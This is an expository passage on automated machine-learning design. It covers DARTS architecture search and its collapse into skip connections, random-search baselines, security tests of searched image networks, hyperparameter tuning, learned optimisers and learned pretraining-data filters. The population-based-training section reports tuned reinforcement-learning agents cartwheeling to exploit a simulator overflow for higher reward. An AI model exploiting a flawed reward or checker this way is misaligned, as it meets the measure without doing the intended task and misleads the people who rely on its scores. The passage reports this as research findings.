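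In an invented example, a cell has one connection and two candidate operations, a skip connection and a convolution. The input is 2 and the correct output is 3 in both training and validation. The skip connection returns 2. The convolution has a single weight w, which starts at 0.5, so it returns 1.

| Stage | Convolution: share and output | Skip: share and output | Cell output |
|---|---|---|---|
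| Start, both α at 0 | 0.50, 1.0 | 0.50, 2.0 | 1.5 |
| End of search, w = 2.25, α = 0 and 0.4 | 0.40, 4.5 | 0.60, 2.0 | 3.0 |
| After selection | dropped | 1.00, 2.0 | 2.0 |

At the start the output is too low, and the skip connection is the better operation because the convolution has barely trained. The step on α therefore raises the skip connection's share, while the step on the weights raises w. In the second row the blended output is exactly right, so neither step changes anything. Selection then keeps the skip connection, and the output falls to 2. Retraining cannot fix this because a skip connection has no weights. If the program had kept the convolution, retraining would have moved w to 1.5 and the output to 3.

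Liu and colleagues show the effect of looking one training step ahead on an even smaller problem, with one α and one weight, w. The training loss is (w − α)² and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Full training always ends at w = α, where the validation loss is (α − 1)², so the best α is 1. Without looking ahead, the program settles at α = 2. Looking ahead by a training step of size 0.1 gives α = 1.67, and a step of size 0.5, which completes the training at once in this problem, gives exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, looking ahead lowered the average test error from 3.00% to 2.76%.

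For that result, Liu and colleagues discarded the weights from the search, stacked 20 copies of the cell and trained the network from scratch. The search space held about 10¹⁸ designs. The best of 24 random layouts from the same space reached 3.29%, which they took as a sign of how much the design of the space matters.

### Did the search do the work?

Li and Talwalkar suspected that earlier comparisons with random choice had been too weak. The developers of one leading method had tried only one random layout. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as their own run of DARTS, in the same search space.

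| Method | Average test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Random choice, 24 layouts (Liu and colleagues) | 3.29% |
| Random choice with partial training, over 700 layouts | 3.03% |
| Random choice with weight sharing | 2.85% |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's run | 2.78% |

Most of the apparent advantage of DARTS disappeared. DARTS probably kept a small lead, because the third row slightly overstates how well random search did. Five further runs brought random search's average error to 2.92%. On a language task, random choice with weight sharing beat DARTS in one run and lost to it in another.

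Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers on new search methods published at leading conferences since 2018. They could not have exactly reproduced any of them, because the published material lacked some combination of code, random seeds and records of later tuning. This gap is more serious than usual for a searched component, because readers often had the final layout but nobody outside the team could rerun the process that chose it. Closing the gap was also expensive, as Li and Talwalkar's own experiments took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

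Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, removed the search method from the comparison altogether. For each of eight methods and five image collections, they trained eight searched layouts and eight drawn at random from the same space, using the same training recipe, and computed

relative improvement = 100 × (searched accuracy − random accuracy) / random accuracy

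If random layouts average 97.0% accuracy and searched ones 97.3%, the improvement is 0.3%. Searched layouts did worse than random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons. For DARTS, the improvement ranged from −0.13% to 0.32%. The largest gain was 2.87%, from StacNAS on CIFAR-100, and the largest loss was 3.44%, from ENAS on the same dataset.

The team then trained 214 random layouts from the DARTS space. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Changing the training recipe moved accuracy by more than three percentage points, while changing only the random seed moved it by 0.13 points on average. Using a deliberately poor set of operations, including filters of 11 by 11 pixels, lowered the average by only 0.18 points. Yang and colleagues concluded that most of the accuracy that papers had credited to search came from the overall structure of the cells and the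 training recipe, both of which people had chosen.

This narrow search space also protected developers from bad outcomes, since even a poor choice by the search program produced a network that was 96% accurate. The protection held only while the space and the data stayed the same.

### The collapse into skip connections

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), Zela, Elsken and colleagues ran DARTS on four simpler search spaces and three image datasets. Three of the spaces were subsets of the original and should have been easier to search. One of these allowed only a convolution or a skip connection, the two operations DARTS had picked most often before, and DARTS chose the skip connection almost every time. The fourth space allowed only a convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of the eight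 connections in one of its cells.

The blended network's validation error kept falling normally, so the obvious explanation, that the optimisation had failed, did not fit. Zela and colleagues stopped the search every five passes, extracted the layout and retrained it from scratch. The test error of the retrained networks fell at first and then rose. In another search space with only 81 possible layouts, all of which they had evaluated beforehand, DARTS came close to the best layout and then moved away from it after about 40 passes.

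They traced the failure to the final selection. The search ends at a blend, and selection jumps from there to the nearest layout with one operation per connection. The cost of the jump depends on how sharply the validation loss curves around the blend. Near a minimum the loss rises by roughly

½ × λ × d²

where d is the distance jumped and λ the curvature in the steepest direction. With d = 0.5, a λ of 0.2 costs 0.025 and a λ of 1.6 costs 0.2. Zela and colleagues computed λ as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the α values. Over 24 layouts from one space, its correlation with test error was 0.87. Low curvature never went with a large drop in accuracy at selection.

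Their first repair stops the search when λ grows too fast. If λ five passes ago was less than 0.75 of its present value, for example 0.30 then and 0.42 now, the program returns the layout from that earlier pass. Another repair runs the search four times, each with a different strength of a penalty on large weights, and selects the best of the four layouts. The penalty keeps the curvature low. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10.

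| Choices for each connection | Random choice with weight sharing | DARTS | DARTS, stopped early | DARTS, varied weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations preselected for that connection | 3.23% | 3.84% | 3.01% | 2.78% |
| Convolution or skip | 3.66% | 4.85% | 3.26% | 3.31% |
| Convolution, skip or nothing | 2.95% | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.51% |
| Convolution or noise | 8.07% | 7.20% | 3.71% | 3.56% |

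Random choice beat plain DARTS in nine of the 12 combinations of search space and image dataset, and lost only where noise was an option. Early stopping improved DARTS in all 12. The varied penalty, which Zela and colleagues recommended, beat random choice in eight. On the original search space, the penalty made no difference on CIFAR-10, the dataset on which Liu and colleagues had developed and tuned DARTS, but it cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 20.58% to 18.01%.

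Liu and colleagues partly foresaw this. They warned that the blend and the selected layout might differ and suggested making the selection gradually, but they did not predict the skip connections. The diagnosis came 15 months after DARTS. Because a layout is readable, anyone who drew the cells that DARTS chose in the smaller spaces could see the fault, and Zela and colleagues remark that the cells looked wrong at a glance. Understanding the cause took much more work. The repair was a few extra lines of code, but *Λ-DARTS* (2022) proposed another remedy for the same collapse three years later.

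### Searched and hand-designed networks under attack

All of these checks measured accuracy on ordinary photographs. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared how networks behave under attack. They trained networks from ten search methods, including DARTS, ENAS, NASNet and AmoebaNet, and seven hand-designed networks, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG. They trained all of them the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet32, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs in 60 categories. The searched networks were often more accurate. On ImageNet32 they scored between 72.2% and 76.8%, and the hand-designed ones between 62.3% and 73.9%.

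The team then carried out five kinds of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes pixels imperceptibly so that the network gives a chosen wrong label | On CIFAR-10, over 90% success against searched networks when the target was the second most likely label and over 75% when it was the least likely; hand-designed networks resisted better |
| Poisoning | Gives random labels to part of the training data | With 20% of CIFAR-100 labels changed, searched networks lost about 4 points more accuracy |
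| Backdoor | Alters the network so that a small trigger pattern forces a chosen label | Close to 100% success against most searched networks on CIFAR-10, at a cost of under 3 points of ordinary accuracy |
| Copying | Questions the network and trains an imitation on its answers | Imitations of searched networks were closer to the original |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a photograph was in the training set | On CIFAR-100, an average AUC more than 0.05 higher for searched networks, with hand-designed ones near 0.5, or chance |

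The searched networks also had weaknesses in common. In one evasion test on 1,000 photographs, more than 300 altered images each fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. A company that replaced one searched network with another after an attack might therefore gain little protection.

Pang and colleagues attribute this to how search programs evaluate candidates. Full training takes too much computation, so most methods judge a layout early in training, which favours layouts that learn quickly at the start. Such networks have a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient at one point is a good guide to the surrounding area, and their gradients vary little from one photograph to another. Before training, this variance was more than 100 times smaller than in the hand-designed networks. These properties help training, but they also help an attacker who uses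 gradients to alter a photograph. The team also found that the layouts had wide, shallow cells and frequent skip connections.

Skip connections cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet and DenseNet are built around them. The training recipe may also have contributed. The 600 epochs, batch size of 96 and initial learning rate of 0.025 match the settings Liu and colleagues used for DARTS cells, and the hand-designed networks might have behaved differently under settings chosen for them.

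One of the ten networks was sampled at random, which helps separate the effect of the search from that of the human-designed search space. For backdoors and membership inference, Pang and colleagues report that the random network is an exception to the weakness the other nine share, and they infer that this weakness comes from the particular layouts that search picks. They report no such exception for evasion, so the search space itself, with its repeated cells, may account for part of that risk.

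Their experiments with repairs suggest that the layout plays a role. Starting from the DARTS cell, they made one version deeper, replaced skip connections with convolutions in another, and did both in a third. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Cell | Evasion success, second most likely label | Evasion success, least likely label | Backdoor success | Membership inference (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
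| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| Fewer skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

All four cells use operations from the same space, so the space cannot explain the differences between them. The repairs were only partial and had drawbacks. Poisoning did more damage to the altered cells, especially the deeper ones, probably because deep cells are harder to fit even to clean data. To produce deeper cells, the search has to train candidates for longer before judging them, which gives up some of the speed that made DARTS attractive. The team also tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked photographs with the correct labels. It brought DARTS roughly level with the hand-designed networks, but several other searched networks remained behind the hand-designed ones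 in both accuracy and resistance.

Avoiding search altogether also has a drawback, since the random network was less accurate than DARTS by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 points on ImageNet32. The CIFAR-10 gap is close to the one Yang and colleagues found between DARTS and random layouts. The other two are much larger than any gap they found for DARTS, perhaps because Pang and colleagues used a space with ten operations instead of eight, or because they happened to draw a poor random network.

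Pang and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Devaguptapu and others, which they say also found searched networks more vulnerable to evasion. Pang and colleagues believed they were the first to study the wider security risks of searched networks, about five years after Zoph and Le's paper. They tested only cell-based search spaces, and mostly gradient-based methods like DARTS, so their results may not hold for programs that search whole networks or train every candidate fully.

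### How far developers adopted searched networks

Zoph and Le's method also produced a recurrent cell for language, which Google added to its TensorFlow software under the name NASCell. Replacing the usual cell in a Google translation system with NASCell raised the translation score by 0.5 points, a gain that Zoph and Le called "not huge". Other researchers applied DARTS-style search to labelling every pixel of an image and to estimating depth from pairs of photographs. By 2021, according to Pang and colleagues, Microsoft, Google and IBM offered services that automate the design of machine learning systems.

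Search had its clearest success with small image networks. Liu and colleagues compared networks limited to 600 million multiply-add operations per photograph, few enough to suit phones. On ImageNet, the best hand-designed network in their comparison got 26.3% of its first guesses wrong, and the best searched one, a version of AmoebaNet, got 24.3% wrong. A program can try far more trade-offs than a person can when the limit on operations is fixed and the measure of success is agreed.

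Hand-designed networks remained competitive where size mattered less. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison on CIFAR-10, the hand-designed PyramidNet had an error of 2.31%, lower than any searched network in the DARTS space, but it had 26 million weights, while the searched networks had about 3 million. On the language task, a hand-designed network had a perplexity of 54.4, and the best cell found by Li and Talwalkar's search had 55.5. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Later language models used the transformer, which people designed, instead of recurrent cells.

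Language models can also replace the controller, since Zoph and Le's controller already output each layout as a string of choices. A developer reporting success with such a search would need the controls that most early papers lacked: networks drawn at random from the same search space, the same training recipe for every network, and several random seeds. Without these controls, an improvement could be due to the person who designed the search space or tuned the training, as it often was in the work that Yang and colleagues examined.

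## Searched hyperparameters, optimisers and update rules

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training recipe affected accuracy more than the searched layout did. Developers have also automated the recipe. Some programs search for good settings, and others produce the rule that updates a network's weights during training.

### Grid search and random search

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) calls hyperparameters the "bells and whistles" of a learning algorithm. Someone must choose these settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the strength of the penalty on large weights, before the algorithm can fit the network's weights. To compare two settings, developers train a network with each and measure each network's error on data held back from training.

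Tuning was traditionally "the job of humans", according to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, because people do well when only a few trials are possible. They often combined manual tuning with grid search, in which a developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program tries every combination. With three values each, there are 243 combinations for five hyperparameters and 59,049 for ten.

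Random search draws each trial's values at random from a permitted range. Bergstra and Bengio argued that it is more efficient than grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter for most datasets, and which ones matter varies between datasets. Suppose the learning rate matters, the weight penalty does not, and good learning rates lie between 0.02 and 0.05. A grid of nine trials that combines three learning rates, say 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with three penalties misses the good range every time. Nine random trials test nine learning rates. If the draws are spread evenly between 0.001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, each has about a 20% chance of landing in the good range, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%.

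Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with experts who had tuned deep belief networks, an early type of deep network, using a mixture of judgement and grid search. Over 32 hyperparameters, random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one, while the experts did better on the other two. Manual tuning also gave the experts some insight into how the error responds to each setting, but it is difficult for other researchers to reproduce.

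Random trials also help with diagnosis, because they show what scores to expect. One of Bergstra and Bengio's experiments used 256 random trials, which can be regrouped into 32 searches of eight to show how much luck affects a small search. A developer who repeats the experiment and scores below 70% on the first four trials can conclude that the hyperparameters are probably not the problem.

### Population-based training and a cartwheeling robot

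Population-based training changes settings during a training run, whereas grid and random search keep them fixed. It trains many networks at once, starting with random settings, and ranks them at regular intervals. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their settings, and multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random. A learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012. If lower rates keep performing better, the rate falls to 0.00064 and then 0.00051 without a hand-written schedule.

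Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, applied several search methods to PETS, a program that learns to predict how a simulated robot will move and plans with those predictions. Human experts had already tuned PETS, but the settings found by search raised its final score about tenfold on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated runner earns reward for moving right as fast as possible.

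Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled, building up far more speed than a running gait allows. In some runs, numbers in the physics simulator, MuJoCo, overflowed. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that MuJoCo then logged a warning that "the simulation is unstable".

The weakness in the simulator and the reward for speed both existed before the search. Agents trained with the experts' settings were not good enough to exploit the weakness, so the failure appeared only when the tuning succeeded. An agent that cartwheeled slightly too slowly to cause an overflow would have scored highly and produced no warning. Zhang and colleagues presented the broken simulator as evidence of the search's success. In their plainer account, Lambert and colleagues also wrote that years of reliance on one benchmark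 had left progress in the field "vulnerable to being gamed", and they called for new simulators and tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' version of population-based training mostly avoided the cartwheeling exploit by accident. They had added backtracking, which returned an agent to an earlier checkpoint when its score dropped sharply. An agent has to stumble before it can learn to cartwheel, and stumbling lowers its score. When they tuned the planner's settings with backtracking, the whole population learned to run fast and most agents scored around 10,000. When they instead tuned the prediction networks' settings without backtracking, the top five agents averaged about 50,000.

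The search produced readable lists of numbers, but these settings were hard to reuse. Schedules that changed during training did not carry over even to a second run of the same task, and fixed settings did not carry over to other tasks. The original description of population-based training also left unclear whether a copied agent should also inherit the data that the better agent had collected. When Zhang and colleagues left the data out, HalfCheetah scores fell by 25% in one experiment and 75% in the other.

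### Optimisers as formulas and as networks

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients, which show how the error would change with each weight, into changes to the weights. Adam, one of the most widely used, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

new w = w − η × m / √v

Here η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor and correct both averages for starting at zero.

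A learned optimiser replaces such a formula with a trained network. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) was the largest at the time. Each weight in the model being trained has its own tiny network, with two layers of four units, which takes in information such as recent gradients and outputs the weight's next change. A larger recurrent network, with one copy for each block of weights, sets the weights of these tiny networks. Its inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed.

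Training VeLO was a nested problem, as in DARTS. In the inner loop, the optimiser trained a model from start to finish. In the outer loop, the program shifted the optimiser's weights in a random direction and in the opposite direction, trained a model with each version, and moved the weights towards the version that ended with the lower loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month.

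VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks, and was more than four times faster on about half of them. Metz and colleagues then looked for tasks where VeLO did worse than a tuned baseline.

| | Range in VeLO's training | Result outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Few models above 25 million weights | Fell behind above about 500 million weights and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion |
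| Length of run | Up to 200,000 steps | On a model of crystal energies, beat a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, then got worse in absolute terms from 200,000 |
| Starting point | Random weights | Simply continuing a finished run was the worst of the methods tested in 52% of 620 tasks |
| Reinforcement learning | None | A simulated four-legged robot walked, but earned much less than with Adam; under another training method it only stood still |

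Metz and colleagues found that many runs on a language model with 100 million weights diverged because the values passed between layers grew without limit. They made training stable by adding weight decay, a small hand-written term that shrinks the weights at each step. The optimiser then beat a baseline with a tuned learning rate when each step used little data, but lagged behind it when each step used a lot. Weight decay also gave a supposedly tuning-free optimiser a setting to tune, and it did not stabilise the model with 8 billion weights.

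Faults in a run with VeLO may also be harder to notice. Metz and colleagues trained it only to reach a low final loss, so the loss can stall or rise partway through a run and then drop sharply just before the end. A developer using Adam would treat a rising loss as a warning, but with VeLO it could be normal.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks. VeLO needs to know in advance how many steps the run will last, and its results depended heavily on this number. On a task of predicting advertisement clicks, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when the researchers set the number to 75% of the permitted steps. On a task with molecules, it succeeded only at 100%. The table shows the training loss after a fixed number of steps for VeLO and the best of five hand-written optimisers with default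 settings. Lower is better.

| Task | Best hand-written optimiser | VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement clicks | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
| Medical scans | 0.2692 | 0.2804 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
| Molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0153 |

Metz and colleagues had found the reverse for molecules, the only one of their six large tasks on which VeLO lost to Adam. They had tuned Adam over 20 trials, whereas Rezk and colleagues used it untuned, which may explain the difference. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO did not consistently beat the hand-written methods or train faster, and they doubted that its benefits would justify the resources spent training it.

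### Reading a learned optimiser

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, tried to work out what such networks compute. They trained a separate optimiser for each of four small problems, the largest being a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each optimiser beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers had tuned those three by random search with 2,500 samples.

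Their main tool was a graph of the weight changes the optimiser produced for a range of gradients, with its internal state held fixed. For plain gradient descent, the graph is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, shifts the line up or down. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens it at both ends. The learned optimisers' graphs showed all of these shapes.

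The team also looked for fixed points, internal states that barely change when the gradient is zero. Near such a point the network behaves almost like a set of simple equations:

new vⱼ = βⱼ × vⱼ + αⱼ × g + constant

This is momentum, where βⱼ is the fraction of the earlier motion that persists and αⱼ is the learning rate. If βⱼ is 0.9 and the gradient falls to zero, a motion of 1 shrinks to 0.9, then 0.81, ignoring the constant. In some of the optimisers, the βⱼ they extracted exactly matched the best tuned value for ordinary momentum, and performance matched too. They also found schedules for the learning rate and new ways of adapting it.

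Opaque weights can therefore become partly readable, but making them so takes a research project. These optimisers took only the gradient as input, and each handled one small problem. VeLO takes many more inputs, and its step sizes vary by up to a factor of a million between blocks of weights in the same task. Metz and colleagues still say learned optimisers are often harder to understand than hand-designed ones.

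### Lion and a discovered reinforcement learning rule

Google researchers produced a readable optimiser by searching over short programs instead of training a network. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced the result, Lion. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, the search combined an evolutionary algorithm with a simplification of the programs it found. *Grams* (2024), which proposes a different optimiser, gives the whole rule in three lines:

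u = sign(β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g)

new w = w − η × u

new m = β₂ × m + (1 − β₂) × g

The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative. If β₁ is 0.9, m is 0.3 and g is −2, the bracket is 0.27 − 0.20 = 0.07, so the weight falls by η. If g is −3, the bracket is −0.03, and the weight rises by the same amount. Lion saves memory because it does not need Adam's v. It matched or beat Adam on several language tasks and cut the computation for some image generators by up to 2.3 times, and Google uses it in a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The researchers also identified settings where the gains were small or statistically insignificant.

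Lion's steps do not shrink as a weight nears its best value, a weakness that a reader can find with simple arithmetic. If the learning rate is 0.0001 and a weight is 0.00003 above its best value, the next step takes it to 0.00007 below. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* reports that Lion's abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models. It also describes a refined version that uses the arctangent, which is close to zero for small inputs and levels off for large ones. Developers could make this repair by changing the function in one line of code.

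In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that it was still an open question whether a program could discover replacements for the basic concepts of reinforcement learning. Five years later in *Nature*, DeepMind's Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented DiscoRL, an update rule that is itself a neural network. In a conventional method, an agent predicts quantities that a person defined, such as the total reward it can expect after an action. A DiscoRL agent also makes predictions with no predefined meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, determines how both the predictions and the agent's choices should change. The researchers trained the meta-network on a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusted it so that the agents performed better.

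The researchers trained the first version of DiscoRL on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of games. They then trained a second version on all three collections and tested both versions on three further games. The rule did well in games it had not seen and improved as they added training environments. These tests were all games, so they do not show whether DiscoRL would have trouble far outside its training range, as VeLO did.

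Oh and colleagues found that the unnamed predictions tracked upcoming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices were about to become, which partly explains what the rule does. They also made the whole process deterministic, so it can be repeated exactly, and released the code and the second version's weights. Most of the architecture searches that Li and Talwalkar checked lacked such a record. A developer can reproduce a DiscoRL update they disagree with, but can't correct it by editing a line of code.

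### Hand-written methods that their inventors misunderstood

Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that the principles behind hand-designed optimisers let later researchers find flaws in them. Adam is an example, although finding the flaw took more than three years. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published Adam in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems, where the loss has no misleading dips. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) showed that the proof was wrong and gave problems on which Adam converges to the worst solution.

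One of their examples has a single weight x between −1 and 1. With concrete numbers, the loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the other two. The losses over three steps add up to x, so the best value is −1. The table shows Adam's moves, in multiples of the learning rate, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1 once the pattern has settled.

| Gradient | v | Adam's move | Move with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
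| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Sum over three steps | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The large gradient raises v immediately, so Adam shrinks the only step that moves x in the right direction. By the next steps v has mostly decayed, so the small gradients have almost their full effect and x drifts up to 1. Reddi and colleagues' fix uses the largest v so far, here 8.21, instead of the current one, and x moves in the right direction. The β₂ of 0.1 in this example is far below the usual 0.999, but they also proved that Adam with common settings can fail on some convex problem.

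The repair adds one line to Adam, yet many researchers did not use it. The repaired version is missing from both the 15 hand-written optimisers that Metz and colleagues tuned in 2022 and the five that Rezk and colleagues used in 2023. Adam worked well enough in practice that its broken convergence guarantee seldom mattered.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard average and spread, also had a mistaken explanation. Its inventors, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, said in 2015 that it speeds up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable while the earlier layers change. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added shifting random noise after the normalisation, which made the distributions less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy networks still trained about as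 well as networks with normalisation and no added noise. The researchers proposed that batch normalisation instead helps by making the loss smoother.

### Readable rules and known authors

Adam and batch normalisation are hand-designed and each only a few lines long, yet their inventors got an important point wrong for about three years. As with HOG, being able to read the formula did little to help them foresee what it would do inside a large network.

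Whether people can read an update rule seems to matter more for repairing it than whether a person or a program produced it. People wrote Adam and a program found Lion, but developers could fix either by changing a line. For VeLO, which is a neural network, developers added weight decay from outside, and this only partly worked. Improving the optimiser itself would mean training it again on a wider range of tasks. The evidence is limited, because Adam's flaw was mostly theoretical and nobody has tried to fix the same fault in both a formula and a network.

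Human designers still tend to give reasons of the kind that searched layouts lacked. Reddi and colleagues could therefore check a proof, and Santurkar and colleagues could test a stated mechanism. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparison between the methods that produce learning rules, and compared trained networks with code proposed by language models.

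The evolved optimiser in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) is readable, but its developers can only suggest why parts of it work. Like Lion, it uses signs, but it keeps some of Adam's terms. It replaces Adam's correction for averages that start at zero with small initial learning rates, which its developers think may have the same effect. Its β₂ is 0.936, so v reflects roughly the last 16 steps, compared with about 1,000 at Adam's usual 0.999. The search tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and the developers say the short memory needs checking on longer runs. A task with rare, large gradients could be a useful test, because the version of Adam in Reddi and colleagues' example failed by forgetting such gradients too quickly.

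## Learned filters for training data

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and most raw web text is of little use to them. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, yields around 20 terabytes of extracted text a month. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), most of it is gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Developers first removed this material with written rules, and many now also use trained classifiers.

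### Written rules and C4's blocked words

"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer" (2019) introduced C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, made by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot with hand-written rules.

| Condition | What the program removes |
|---|---|
| A line has fewer than three words or no closing punctuation | The line |
| A page has fewer than five sentences | The page |
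| A page contains "lorem ipsum" placeholder text | The page |
| A language detector is less than 99% sure that the page is English | The page |
| A page contains any word on a list of "bad" words | The page |

The language detector is a trained classifier, but a person can apply the other rules by hand. One rule removes lines that don't end in punctuation, so a shop page that reads "Blue mug", "£8" and "Add to basket" loses every line. A poem without punctuation at the ends of its lines loses every line too, and a developer could predict that loss from the rule alone.

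*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares rebuilt versions of C4 with and without the list of blocked words. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (roughly, words), or 21%. The removed pages were about three times as long on average as the ones that stayed. Under such a rule, longer pages are more likely to be removed simply because they contain more words. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of containing a listed word, and a page of 4,000 words has a 33% chance.

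Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The list was most likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a hand-checked sample of these removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, so the list had removed them wrongly.

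The researchers also estimated each page's dialect with a model based on tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model based on tweets may misjudge longer web pages, but such errors would not easily explain so wide a gap.

The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, where a wrong match removes one suggestion, but in C4 a wrong match removes a whole page. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web data and published a version of C4 without this filter.

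### How a learned filter works

A learned filter selects pages by how closely they resemble good examples, rather than by whether they break a rule. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from OpenAI's description.

They collected 80 million words each from books, Wikipedia and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts as positive examples, and 240 million words of random Common Crawl text as negative examples. They then trained a logistic regression on short word sequences. It computes a weighted sum, as the mail filter does, and puts it through the same sigmoid curve as Google's search signals, with a midpoint of 0 and a steepness of 1. Suppose training has given "according to" a weight of 1.2, "published in" 0.6 and "add to basket" −2.0. A page with the first two phrases has a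 sum of 1.8 and scores 0.86. A page with "add to basket" and "published in" has a sum of −1.4 and scores 0.20. The rebuilt classifier labelled 91.7% of held-out text correctly.

Finally, developers must use the scores to select pages. They may keep every page above a cut-off, or sample pages at random with better odds for higher scores, as OpenAI did. Two widely used filters from 2024 follow the same steps with different components. One is the filter in *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares ways of building training sets and whose dataset is known as DCLM. It uses fastText, a small, fast text classifier. The other filter produced FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of a large web collection called FineWeb.

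| | GPT-3's classifier | DCLM's fastText filter | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of "quality" | Books, Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit | Synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Scores from 0 to 5 for educational value, which the language model Llama-3-70B gave to about 450,000 pages |
| Contrast | Random web pages | Random web pages | Pages with low scores |
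| Classifier | Logistic regression on word sequences | fastText on words and word pairs | A network with 110 million weights that reads up to 512 tokens |
| Selection | Random draw weighted by score | Top 10% of pages | Usually a score of 3 or more |

People still shape these filters by choosing the training examples. Most of the DataComp-LM team's experiments with fastText were about which positive examples to use. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that question-and-answer text dominates the set they chose, whereas older filters relied on encyclopedias and books. FineWeb-Edu's classifier resembles a reward model trained on another language model's judgments.

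### Gains over rules, and where they come from

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reported that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on benchmarks than models trained on the wider FineWeb collection, which was filtered only by rules. Godey, Antoun and colleagues, an independent French team, found the same pattern on a small scale for *Gaperon* (2025). They trained four models of 1.5 billion weights on 50 billion tokens each. One was trained on web text cleaned with rules much like FineWeb's, two on the parts of that text that the team's own classifier rated highly, and one on FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on the classifier's top 10% had the best average scores on five English benchmarks.

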